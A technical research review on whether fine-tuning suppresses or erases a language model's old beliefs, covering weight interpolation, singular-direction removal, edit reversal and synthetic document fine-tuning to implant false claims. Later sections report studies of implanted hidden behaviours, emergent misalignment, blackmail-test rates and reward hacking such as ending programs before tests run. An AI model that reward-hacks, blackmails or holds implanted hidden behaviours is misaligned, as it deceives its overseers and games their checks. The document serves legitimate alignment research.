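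The result would be informative if the curves for linked questions bent away from the straight line in the same way. The experimenter would also need curves for unlinked questions, because an intruder threshold or other general disturbance could bend every curve at once. One way to get them is to teach the same model a second false claim, such as that Toronto is the capital of Canada. If the Australian answers move together but differently from the Canadian ones, they are more likely to share a basis. The measure works poorly for answers that barely changed, because the denominator is then close to zero.

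Research on training has made similar comparisons. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) groups examples whose losses change in similar ways, which reveals sudden improvements that don't show up in the total loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures as evidence that a model has really reorganized.

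However, changes can look simultaneous because the measurements are too far apart. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that one language model seemed to improve at using contexts of every length at the same time, while a modified version improved at one length after another. The first model improved later in training, when saved checkpoints were further apart, which might explain why its improvement looked simultaneous. Similarly, steps of 0.25 in α could make answers that return at different values of α seem to return together.

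### A matched experiment

An experiment to test both predictions could train three models from the same base:

- The assertion model learns to state that Sydney is the capital, in many wordings.
- The reasoning model learns to draw conclusions from that claim and act on them, as well as to state it.
- The mixed model also learns to state the claim, but half its reasoning examples follow from "Sydney" and half from "Canberra".

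The documents should have the same length and style, or a difference between the curves might come from the format. The models should also use the same learning rate and LoRA rank, and each run should stop at the same margin on direct questions held out of training. Repeating the experiment with many false claims and several random seeds would show whether a difference is consistent.

The training data doesn't guarantee that the assertion model has suppressed its belief or that the reasoning model has revised its belief, so the experimenter has to check both first at α = 1. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used suitable tests in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They gave models practical tasks that depend on a false claim, and asked for its consequences and for numerical estimates that depend on it through several steps. They also tested whether a model kept asserting the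 claim after a user questioned it and then cited authoritative sources against it. They read the middle-layer activations for words such as "false" and "wrong", which might appear if the model represented the claim as untrue.

These measures can disagree. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its prompt. For some kinds of claim, the model reasoned from a new claim nearly as often as models trained separately on each claim, but it backed down more readily when a user disagreed. They also rewarded a model for using a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt, and they warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. For the same reason, tests of the reasoning model should include kinds of question that its training left out.

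The experimenter would then move all three models back towards the base, measure the margin on each question along the way, and compare the results with the straight line that output mixing gives.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| On direct questions, "Canberra" returns earlier and more steeply in the assertion model than in the reasoning model | The argument from shape |
| "Canberra" returns more steeply in the reasoning model, while different wordings return one by one in the assertion model | The rival prediction |
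| All three models follow the curves that their margins predict | Neither, since shape would depend on the margins |
| Linked answers bend together in the reasoning model but not in the mixed model, and the answers about Canada follow a different curve | Joint return as a sign that the answers share a basis |

For direct questions, the third result seems most likely if the updates are small, because the network should then respond almost linearly. That would be evidence against diagnosing belief from how steeply one answer returns. It would leave joint return untested, because straight curves can't show whether linked answers share a basis. If the curves did bend, and those for the reasoning model's linked answers bent differently from one another, training might have installed the answers separately, even though the model passed every test at α = 1.

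## Removing only part of the fine-tuning update

Shrinking the whole task vector brings "Canberra" back sooner or later whatever training did to it, because the path ends at the base weights. Removing a chosen part of the update stops short of the base:

θ = θ1 − τ_part

Removing τ_part leaves every other change from training in place. If removing a small τ_part brings back "Canberra", the remaining changes can't have destroyed what the network needs to produce that answer.

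Suppose, as before, that fine-tuning takes the margin from 4 to −2, and that the update consists of ten equally large components. If one component accounts for 5 points of that 6-point drop, then to first order removing it alone raises the margin to +3. If all ten contribute equally, removing one raises the margin only to −1.4, and the model still answers "Sydney".

The size of the removed part matters, since removing most of the update gives back something close to the base model. How the experimenter picks the part also matters, because someone who tries hundreds of parts until "Canberra" appears may have found one whose removal produces that answer by chance.

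### Singular directions

A common way to divide up a weight update is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

ΔW = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first term takes the component of the layer's input along v1, multiplies it by σ1, and adds the result to the output along u1. The squared strengths add up to the squared size of ΔW, which is the sum of its squared entries, so a term's share of the update is its squared strength divided by that total.

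An update with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) is the sum of two terms. The stronger term has every entry equal to 3 and a strength of 6. The other has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a strength of 2. The stronger term therefore accounts for 6²/(6² + 2²) = 36/40, or 90 percent, of the update's squared size.

Suppose the layer's input is (1, 0) for a question about one old fact and (0, 1) for a question about another. The update changes the layer's outputs by (4, 2) and (2, 4). The strongest term contributes (3, 3) to each change. Removing it leaves only the weaker term's changes, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which move the two outputs in opposite directions.

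### Old facts hidden in OLMo 2

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition to test whether a language model had lost the facts it no longer recalled. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents stating new facts and tracked 422 older facts, such as who manufactures a product. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked the first token of the right answer highest for 87 percent of the older facts.

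In one run, the new facts were about invented people, whose employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages were assigned at random. In another, they were about real products and their manufacturers. At several points in each run, the team copied the model, subtracted the term with the largest singular value from the update to each of 112 weight matrices, and tested the edited copy. They then continued training the unedited model. The removed term made up about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical update.

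| New facts, training step | Old facts recalled, % | Old facts after removal, % | New facts recalled, % | New facts after removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size instead left recall of the old facts exactly where training had left it.

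Removing the strongest term also made the model lose many of the new facts, so the edit might simply have undone some of the training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared each edited model with the unedited checkpoint that recalled as many new facts. In the product run, edited models that recalled 21, 34 and 66 percent of the new facts recalled 88, 88 and 79 percent of the old ones, compared with 81, 73 and 72 percent for the matching checkpoints. Ordinary training never produced these combinations of old and new recall.

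An earlier checkpoint is not the same as a shrunken update, though, as the experiment with planted numbers showed. A term with 15 percent of the update's squared size has about 39 percent of its length (√0.15), so a control matched for length would shrink the whole update by 39 percent, to α = 0.61. If that brought back as many old facts and lost as many new ones as removing the strongest direction, that direction would have no special role.

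### Why one direction can hide many facts

Palit and colleagues explain the result with a small network that links keys to answers. A key is a vector that represents the subject and the question. Keys resemble one another because the questions do:

k = √s μ + √(1 − s) e

The unit vector μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one fact, and s sets how much the keys share. Training on a new fact b changes the first weight matrix in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ, where δ_b is the gradient of that fact's loss with respect to the network's internal state. For an old fact with key k_a, the internal state then moves in proportion to −(k_b · k_a)δ_b. In a high-dimensional space the specific parts of two keys are nearly perpendicular, so k_b · k_a is close to s for every pair. Averaged over the new facts, every old fact moves in the same direction, in proportion to

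−s × (average δ over the new facts)

This shared part of the update has a single input direction, μ, so one singular term can capture most of it. It is large when the new answers all come from a group that the old facts don't use, because every new fact then pushes towards that group. The old answers then rank below the new group but keep their order relative to one another.

A transformer trained on synthetic biographies behaved this way. After some fine-tuning on new people, it recalled only 12 percent of the affected old facts, but for 86 percent of those affected facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own group. Part of the lost recall returned as training continued on the same new people, with no old facts in the data.

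Palit and colleagues attribute this recovery to normalization, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the parts of the state that distinguish one fact from another. At first this lowers the loss, because those parts point to wrong answers for the new people. Once they point to the right answers, shrinking them becomes a hindrance, and training reverses the shift. Changes specific to each old fact build up more slowly, and training does not reverse them.

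In OLMo 2, old facts partly recovered in the run with invented people but not in the run with products, where the shared direction stayed useful because a product's type hints at its manufacturer. When recall had fallen from 87 to 55 percent and was still falling, removing one direction per matrix brought it up to 79 percent, so the decline did not mean that the facts were gone.

### Undoing an edit without the original model

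The new facts in OLMo 2 didn't contradict the old ones. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied edits that replace one answer with another, as in the "Sydney" example. They made most of the edits with ROME, which changes a single fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix in a middle layer.

Anyone with the original matrix can subtract it from the edited one to recover the edit exactly. Youssef and colleagues assumed that only the edited weights were available, so they decomposed the edited matrix, which is the original plus the edit, and dropped its strongest terms, hoping these came mostly from the edit. The table shows the percentage of 310 edits for which the model's next token again matched the one it gave before the edit.

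| Terms dropped | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 87 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
| 5 | 91 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| 15 | 94 | 79 | 80 | 63 |

In GPT2-XL, the strongest term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). Dropping it almost fully reverts the edit, so the return of the old answer is hardly more informative than it would be at α = 0. The Llama result is more interesting because the similarity was only 0.20, and dropping 15 terms must have removed parts of the original matrix along with the edit. The original answers still mostly came back, without a copy of the base model. This recovery was helped by the fact that ROME had changed no other matrix.

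With 15 terms removed, Llama gave the edited answer to 6 percent of the prompts, the original answer to 80 percent, and some other answer to about 14 percent. For example, when asked about the citizenship of the singer Doug Paisley, the original model answered Canada and the edited model answered Belgium, but with the terms removed it answered the United States. Likewise, a model that stopped answering "Sydney" would not necessarily go back to answering "Canberra".

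Other editing methods are harder to reverse. AlphaEdit keeps its changes out of the strongest terms by confining them to directions that should not affect the knowledge it is meant to preserve. At best, dropping 475 terms in GPT2-XL restored 81 percent of the original outputs, and dropping 2,162 in Llama 3 restored 64 percent. Removing thousands of terms is not a small change. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many matrices, so the strongest terms of the resulting weights would probably belong mostly to the base model. For a model fine-tuned to say "Sydney", it makes more sense to decompose the update than the finished weights.

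### Deleting a few neurons

A part of the update can also be a handful of neurons. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred one more time than "a", so a network could get the right number by counting "a" and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition to an old ability a wrapper.

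When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the network count "a" again, and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned network's activations.

The team chose the neurons whose deletion most reduced the loss on the old task, so the search was selecting for recovery of the ability. Still, deleting neurons can only remove parts of a network, and it would be surprising if that alone created a counting procedure. Running the same search on a network that had never learned to count "a" would show how much the selection contributes.

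The wrapper formed because the old ability was useful for the new task. With a learning rate ten times as high and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the attention patterns that did the counting in one of the networks. There is less reason to expect a wrapper when a model is fine-tuned to answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", because the old answer doesn't help it produce the new one.

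Jain and colleagues also trained story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One of them then used twists in 12 percent of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model used them in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Because the two models started at the same rate, this is a fairer test of whether an ability survived than most relearning experiments.

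### Fast suppression and slow erosion

In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, training eventually destroyed the support for the old behaviour too, so the experiments can show how long that support lasts. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces the symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace those, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. During pretraining, every symbol has six interchangeable rules at each level. The fine-tuning sequences use only three of the six, so they contain no examples of the other three, but also nothing that contradicts them.

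Fine-tuning suppressed the deleted rules level by level, starting with the lowest. The time needed to suppress rules at level ℓ scaled as 3^(ℓ/2), so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher-level rules change more slowly because they are less strongly correlated with individual tokens, which weakens the training signal.

Two tests showed that the networks could still process these rules in their input. Replacing a kept rule in the input with a deleted one that had the same meaning hardly changed the network's internal state. When the context contained deleted rules but the correct last token followed from kept ones, predictions stayed close to the best possible. Both results began to worsen at the same late stage of training.

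The two processes also depended differently on the learning rate η. Adam, the optimizer they used, takes steps of roughly size η however large the gradient is. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the weights travel a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the steps are random, the distance is only about η√t. Reaching a fixed distance D therefore takes

- D/η steps under a steady push;
- D²/η² steps under random drift.

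Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make the first process take ten times as many steps and the second a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates across a tenfold range. With steps rescaled to match, the curves for generation coincided under the tenfold rule, and those for internal representations coincided under the hundredfold rule.

Two common tests for surviving knowledge would have misled an observer here. When the team gave a network the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, it understood the text but finished the sequence almost entirely with kept rules, so a hint did not bring the old behaviour back. Relearning was no better as a guide to the lowest level. There it took longer than learning from scratch even while the representations were intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. The three higher levels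 were much faster to relearn than to learn from scratch. (The relearning test used one random seed.)

In the bilingual replication, a model with about 34 million weights had almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of fine-tuning on English. To measure comprehension, the team compared the model's internal state after a French sentence with its state after the same sentence with the words shuffled. The two states became much more alike only after step 100, which suggests that the model was becoming less able to tell French sentences from shuffled French words. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, whose grammar has far less in common with English.

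The main experiments didn't interpolate weights or remove parts of an update, so what follows about those methods is inference. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights left the fast suppression unchanged, so a small displacement was enough to cause it. After a long run, the update should therefore have a small systematic part that suppresses the deleted rules and a larger part from random drift. Removing the systematic part should bring the rules back at an early checkpoint but not at a late one. Setting α to 0 would bring them back at both, so only selective removal could reveal a difference between the two checkpoints.

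Palit and colleagues found a similar result in one of their synthetic-biography transformers. When recall of the old facts was at its lowest, removing the strongest direction raised it from 54 to 100 percent. After 1,200 steps, the same edit raised it only from 73 to 88 percent.

This separation is less certain when training replaces an old answer. In one variant, Luo and colleagues redrew all the rules at one level of the grammar. The network reverted to predicting what it could from the levels below, then slowly relearned the rest. Their measure tracked adaptation to the new rules but could not show whether the old representations had disappeared.

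### Shrinking the update and relearning the rest

An experimenter can also choose which part of the update to remove by specifying the training data responsible for it. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) do this with a method called SHIFT. It is meant to turn a model fine-tuned on a mixture of data to forget and data to retain into the model that training on the retained data alone would have produced.

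SHIFT makes a temporary copy of the model, moves its weights halfway back to the base, and trains it briefly on the retained data. Moving the weights back weakens everything the model learned in fine-tuning. The brief training then restores whatever the retained data support, so what stays weakened should mostly be what the model learned only from the other data.

This works exactly if logits are linear in the weights and the relearning runs to completion. Let Pτ be the part of the task vector that the retained data determine. Shrinking by a fraction ρ removes ρτ, and relearning puts back ρPτ, so the net change is

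−ρ(τ − Pτ)

Training on the retained data alone would have given θ0 + Pτ, which differs from the fine-tuned model by −(τ − Pτ). The copy has therefore moved a fraction ρ of the way from the fine-tuned model to θ0 + Pτ. With ρ = ½, doubling the change gives θ0 + Pτ.

Real networks aren't linear, and the relearning lasts only 16 steps in the main experiments. Luong and Chen therefore discard the copy after comparing its predictions with the current model's. They extrapolate the differences in predictions on the data to forget, then train the current model towards the result. The whole process runs for four rounds. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, they measured each method's distance from the retrained model on four scores between 0 and 1. The average distance was 0.019 for SHIFT and 0.071 for the next best method.

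The relearning step contributed less than the theory might suggest. In one test, leaving it out lowered a combined score for forgetting and usefulness only from 0.623 to 0.617, although at twice the learning rate, leaving it out nearly doubled the distance to the retrained model. Luong and Chen also measured the differences between the temporary copy's log-probabilities and the original model's, then doubled them, as the theory prescribes for ρ = ½. After doubling, text about authors the model had never seen was more probable by 0.96 nats per token, a factor of about 2.6. Partial reversion therefore changes answers well beyond the subject of interest.

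In the example of Australia's capital, the method could treat the "Sydney" documents as the data to forget and similar documents about other cities as the data to retain. This would help separate the claim from the style of the documents. It would not show whether the "Sydney" documents had suppressed the old answer or destroyed it, because the method's target is the base model plus some harmless training, and that model outputs "Canberra" in either case.

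### Surviving information and surviving belief

A restored answer may never have been lost, which is worth checking before interpreting its return. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions. The model's exact-match score on open trivia questions then fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, while its accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions barely changed. They examined 300 answers that had been right before fine-tuning and were now marked wrong. In 77 percent of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90 percent of the 300.

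Even before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 missed 54 of the 422 facts that Palit and colleagues tracked. For 47 of those 54, it ranked the right answer first among the possible answers but scored a continuation that wasn't an answer higher. An edit that appears to restore answers like these may only restore the model's tendency to answer briefly. Comparing the logit for "Canberra" with those for other cities would avoid this confusion.

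If the answer really had gone, its return after a small removal is good evidence that the information survived, but not necessarily that the belief did. People who learned in the 1990s that Kazakhstan was moving its capital from Almaty to what is now Astana didn't forget that Almaty had been the capital. They can still use that knowledge to make sense of an old map, but they wouldn't go to Almaty to visit the parliament. If one of them forgot about the move, they might answer "Almaty" again, but that wouldn't mean they had believed it was the capital all along.

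A model with part of its update removed is a different model with its own dispositions, so to find out what the fine-tuned model believes, we have to look at how it behaves before the removal. This evidence works best alongside the results of the removal. In the table, the unedited model always gives "Sydney" as the capital, and the trip is to the national capital.

| Destination chosen by the unedited model | Stated capital after removing a small part | Likely reading |
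|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" | Suppression: the old information survives and still guides plans |
| Canberra | "Sydney" | The old information still guides plans, but something other than the removed part produces "Sydney" |
| Sydney | "Canberra" | The information survives, but there is no sign that the model still believes it |
| Sydney | "Sydney" or a third city | No evidence that the old answer survives, though the experimenter may have removed the wrong part |

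The third row is compatible with full belief revision. A representationalist might be more inclined to speak of a stored belief here. But even on that view, a belief must play a role in thought, and a representation that affects nothing until someone edits the weights has no such role.

The evidence on OLMo 2 and on ROME edits concerns the last columns of such a table. It shows which answers came back, measured by a single token, but not what the unedited models did with the old facts. The grammar experiments provide evidence of that kind, since the unedited networks kept using deleted rules to interpret their input. The counting networks did something similar if they still counted "a" to report the number of "b"s.

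For a model in the third row, the experimenter could check which other answers change with the stated capital. If removing one small part of the update also changes the visitor's destination back to Canberra, the same component probably supported both "Sydney" answers. If the visitor still goes to Sydney, training must have given that answer some separate support. This is harder to test with a LoRA adapter, because an adapter of rank 4 has only four singular terms in each matrix. The strongest term might make up most of the update, so the experimenter should report its share of the update and compare the result of removing it with that of shrinking the whole adapter enough to move the weights the same distance.

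## Implanted false beliefs as weight differences

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants a claim in a model by training it on thousands of generated documents that treat the claim as true. A sweep over α requires the original answer, the implanted claim and the weights from before and after training, and researchers who use SDF have all of these. They have also tested whether the resulting models believe the claims, so these models are good test cases for interpolation and subtraction.

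### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one claim per model. One was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really about 350°F. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting reasons and consequences.
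2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for each type.
3. Generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and have the language model criticize and revise them.
4. Put the same tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Train a LoRA adapter to predict the text, leaving the tag out of the loss.

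The documents for one claim cost about $80. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong, but the training is still easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models with five implanted claims and found that activation differences reveal the subject of the documents, much as logit differences do in Diff Mining. Sweeping α therefore scales both the claim and the model's general tendency to bring up cakes.

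Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on questions that required reasoning from the claim. An experimenter could therefore train two models that give the same answer to a direct question but differ in how much they use the claim in their reasoning.

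Another variation used a rank-1 adapter, which changes each weight matrix in only one direction. It did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents but implanted the claims strongly after ten, so a low-rank update does not imply a shallow belief.

### How deeply the claims go

Slocum and colleagues measured whether a model uses the claim elsewhere (generality), whether it keeps the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements (internal representation). They compared SDF with the editing method AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that a language model had written to persuade the model of the claim.

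The generality tests included tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, questions about the claim's consequences, and rough estimates that depend on the claim through several steps, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompted models and SDF models used the claims widely, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

Prompted models were much less robust. Many dropped the claim when told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued against it for four turns. SDF models usually kept it and often argued back. Longer reasoning also did little to dislodge it. In tests on Qwen3-32B with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, the model changed sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

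The internal tests used linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. After SDF or prompting, ordinary probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single smaller model and trained probes on all but one subject at a time. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Identifying a claim as false doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieved it, since the probes may have relied on quirks of the documents, which used words like "surprising" unusually often.

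Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) was weakest on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text stating it, so it only partly believed the claim. Such claims also needed more varied documents. For one of them, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 percent when the team repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

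Success depended heavily on how plausible the base model already found the claim. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in most measures of belief. Comparing return points across claims can therefore mislead. Suppose training takes two claims to the same final margin, m1 = 2, but the base model prefers the truth by 2 for one and by 10 for the other. The linear formula gives return points of 0.5 and 0.83. The less plausible claim would probably also be held more shallowly, so an early return would seem to indicate a shallow belief, even though the base margin could explain both. Comparing two models trained on the same claim avoids this problem.

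Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their sentiment changed on closely related questions, but their behaviour on downstream tasks did not. Those documents were meant to change attitudes, which may be harder for a model to apply in a task than a fact such as an oven temperature.

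### Moving a belief to another checkpoint

Slocum and colleagues trained their adapters on a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues use the name grafting for their alternative, in which the update comes from the pretrained checkpoint:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ

Here θ_post is the assistant's weights and Δ is the update learned from the documents at the pretrained weights, θ_pre. The same sum can be written as

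θ_graft = θ_pre + Δ + (θ_post − θ_pre)

so the grafted model contains the document training and the assistant training, though neither took the other into account.

The table gives their results for the five false claims in Qwen3-14B. Belief is the percentage of answers that express the claim, over 50 questions per claim, including multiple-choice, fill-in and adversarial questions. Capability is the average score on tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following and tool use. The fourth column is the average probability of being real that the model gives to real things, minus the average it gives to things the researchers made up. The last column measures how decisively the model chooses between pairs of items, where 0 would mean that every choice is 50/50.

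| Model | Belief | Capability | Real minus made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Trained directly, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implanted the claims somewhat less strongly but avoided 94 percent of the capability loss and 85 percent of the decisiveness loss. Weaker belief doesn't explain this, because the model whose training was stopped early had about the same level of belief as the grafted one and was still badly damaged. Scaling down the direct adapters also helped little. When belief matched the grafted model's, the real-minus-made-up gap was 68.7 and decisiveness was 38.0, so for these models partial reversion did not separate the false belief from the side effects of implanting it.

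Reality drift, the loss of the distinction between real and made-up things, was larger in models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare. After direct training on documents about those behaviours, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, compared with 18 percent after grafting and 3 percent before training. But grafting can also weaken the intended change. In Llama 3.3 70B, a score for how strongly the model showed the hidden behaviours was 27 before training, 75 after direct training and only 43 after grafting. In the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both methods implanted belief less fully, with scores of 76 for grafting and 73 for direct training.

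### Whether updates add up

The behavioural effects of grafted weights may not add up the way the weights themselves do. To check this, Nutter and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B on documents about animal welfare first and as an assistant second. They compared it with a graft made from the difference between two pretrained models, one trained on the documents and one trained only on ordinary text. The model trained in order scored 46 for the intended behaviour and solved 92 percent of school mathematics problems, while the grafted model scored 72 and solved 65 percent. A directly trained model scored 66 but solved only 3 percent. Grafting harmed mathematical performance much less than direct training did, but it exaggerated the behaviour compared with training in order.

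One reason is that later training can undo earlier training. Another team had trained Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on documents about good values before its assistant training. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, its blackmail rate at that stage was 0 percent, compared with 19 percent for a control model. After supervised fine-tuning, Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5 percent for the trained model and 37 percent for the control. When they added the update from those documents to the control after its fine-tuning, the rate was 1.2 percent. Both models then had the documents' update and assistant training, but only in the model trained on the documents first could the assistant training weaken their effect.

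Grafting also does not work equally well in every model family. In OLMo 3 32B, an adapter trained before post-training caused little damage at every later checkpoint, but this is less impressive because it hardly implanted its beliefs at the final Instruct checkpoint. Nutter and colleagues asked the model about things that the training documents had invented. Before training, the model gave a 24 percent probability that these things were real, compared with 48 percent after grafting and 93 percent after direct training. In its written replies, belief in them was 0, 0 and 90 percent, respectively.

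### A strength of 1 means different things at different checkpoints

Nutter and colleagues also grafted an update learned from chats containing bad medical advice. As in Goodfire's first test, such training can cause harmful replies on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Direct training produced misaligned replies to 15.0 percent of harmless questions. The grafted model's rate was 0.13 percent at α = 1 (about 3 replies in 2,400) and 15.8 percent at α = 3. With a second update, learned from risky financial advice, the rate rose from 0 percent at α = 1 to 12.2 percent at α = 2.5. At these peaks, about nine in ten of the grafted models' replies were still coherent.

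A weak adapter doesn't explain the low misalignment rates at α = 1. For financial advice, the graft's adapter was slightly larger than the one from direct training. Training the graft's adapter for three epochs instead of one made it even larger, but the grafted model showed no misalignment at α = 1.

To first order, an update Δ changes a model's outputs by about JΔ, where the Jacobian J depends on the checkpoint, so the same update can affect two checkpoints differently. Suppose an update lowers the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from 4 to −2 in the pretrained model where it was learned. The assistant starts with a margin of 8 and is half as sensitive to the update, so adding the update scaled by α leaves a margin of 8 − 3α. The assistant still answers "Canberra" at α = 1, with a margin of 5, and switches to "Sydney" only when α exceeds about 2.67.

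The scoring threshold may also have made the change look sharper, since a reply counted as misaligned only if a judge rated its alignment below 30 out of 100.

Grafts of the false claims worked at α = 1, and raising their strength soon broke the model. There is no general rule for converting strengths between assistants, so a return point of 0.7 in one can't be compared with 0.7 in another, even if both use the same adapter.

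### Implanted views and later training

All the tests of belief so far keep the model's weights fixed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how an implanted view affects further training.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn it through reinforcement learning can become misaligned in other ways. Inoculation prompting, which uses a system prompt stating that hacking is acceptable during training, can prevent this wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether implanting the same view beforehand would also work. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks more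 than the original model did.

The model then received coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs with neither documents nor an inoculation prompt. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat.

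The control was another model, trained on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that consequences decide what is right. The original model did not make this link. After learning to hack, the control model gave more consequentialist reasons in its answers to ethical questions. So training on documents could steer later learning when it added a new association, but not when it had to override an old one.

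These results fit poorly with Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, in which prompts produced weaker beliefs than documents. Here, a prompt controlled generalization and the documents didn't. A lack of the implanted view doesn't fully explain this, because models that lacked it should have ended up like the models without documents, and the models with documents ended up worse. The documents had already raised misalignment on one of the ten measures before reinforcement learning began. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment. However, they tested only one model in one environment, and approving of a practice is different from believing a fact.

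### The same false answer with different beliefs behind it

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, come closer to the example of the two capitals. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, using two kinds of training data for each. For the "instructed" data, they told a model to answer as if the false version were true and never to admit that it was false. For the "immersive" data, they described a world in which the false version was true, and its consequences. They removed these instructions and descriptions before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only the resulting answers.

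Both kinds of data taught the models to assert the false version. The researchers then used a truth probe to compare each model's activations for the true and false versions, and called the difference the surviving belief in the true fact. Under instructed training, models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers to two sets of unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77. For 11 of the 12 events, immersive training caused less misalignment than instructed training did, and in most cases the probe then scored the false version as truer than the real one.

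The probe reading is only correlated with misalignment, so conflict between belief and assertion may not be the cause. But these pairs of models share a base and a false claim, and apparently differ in how much of the old belief survives. In related experiments on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, models trained on wrong answers gave them in open replies but still preferred the right answers in multiple-choice questions. For such a model, a sweep over open questions would have a return point between 0 and 1, while a multiple-choice sweep would start with the right answer ahead.

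### Claims in the prompt instead of the weights

Sutradhar and Roger trained their model to accept claims from its prompt because SDF needs a new training run for every claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt. They then tested it on new claims and measured how often its replies acted on the claim without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

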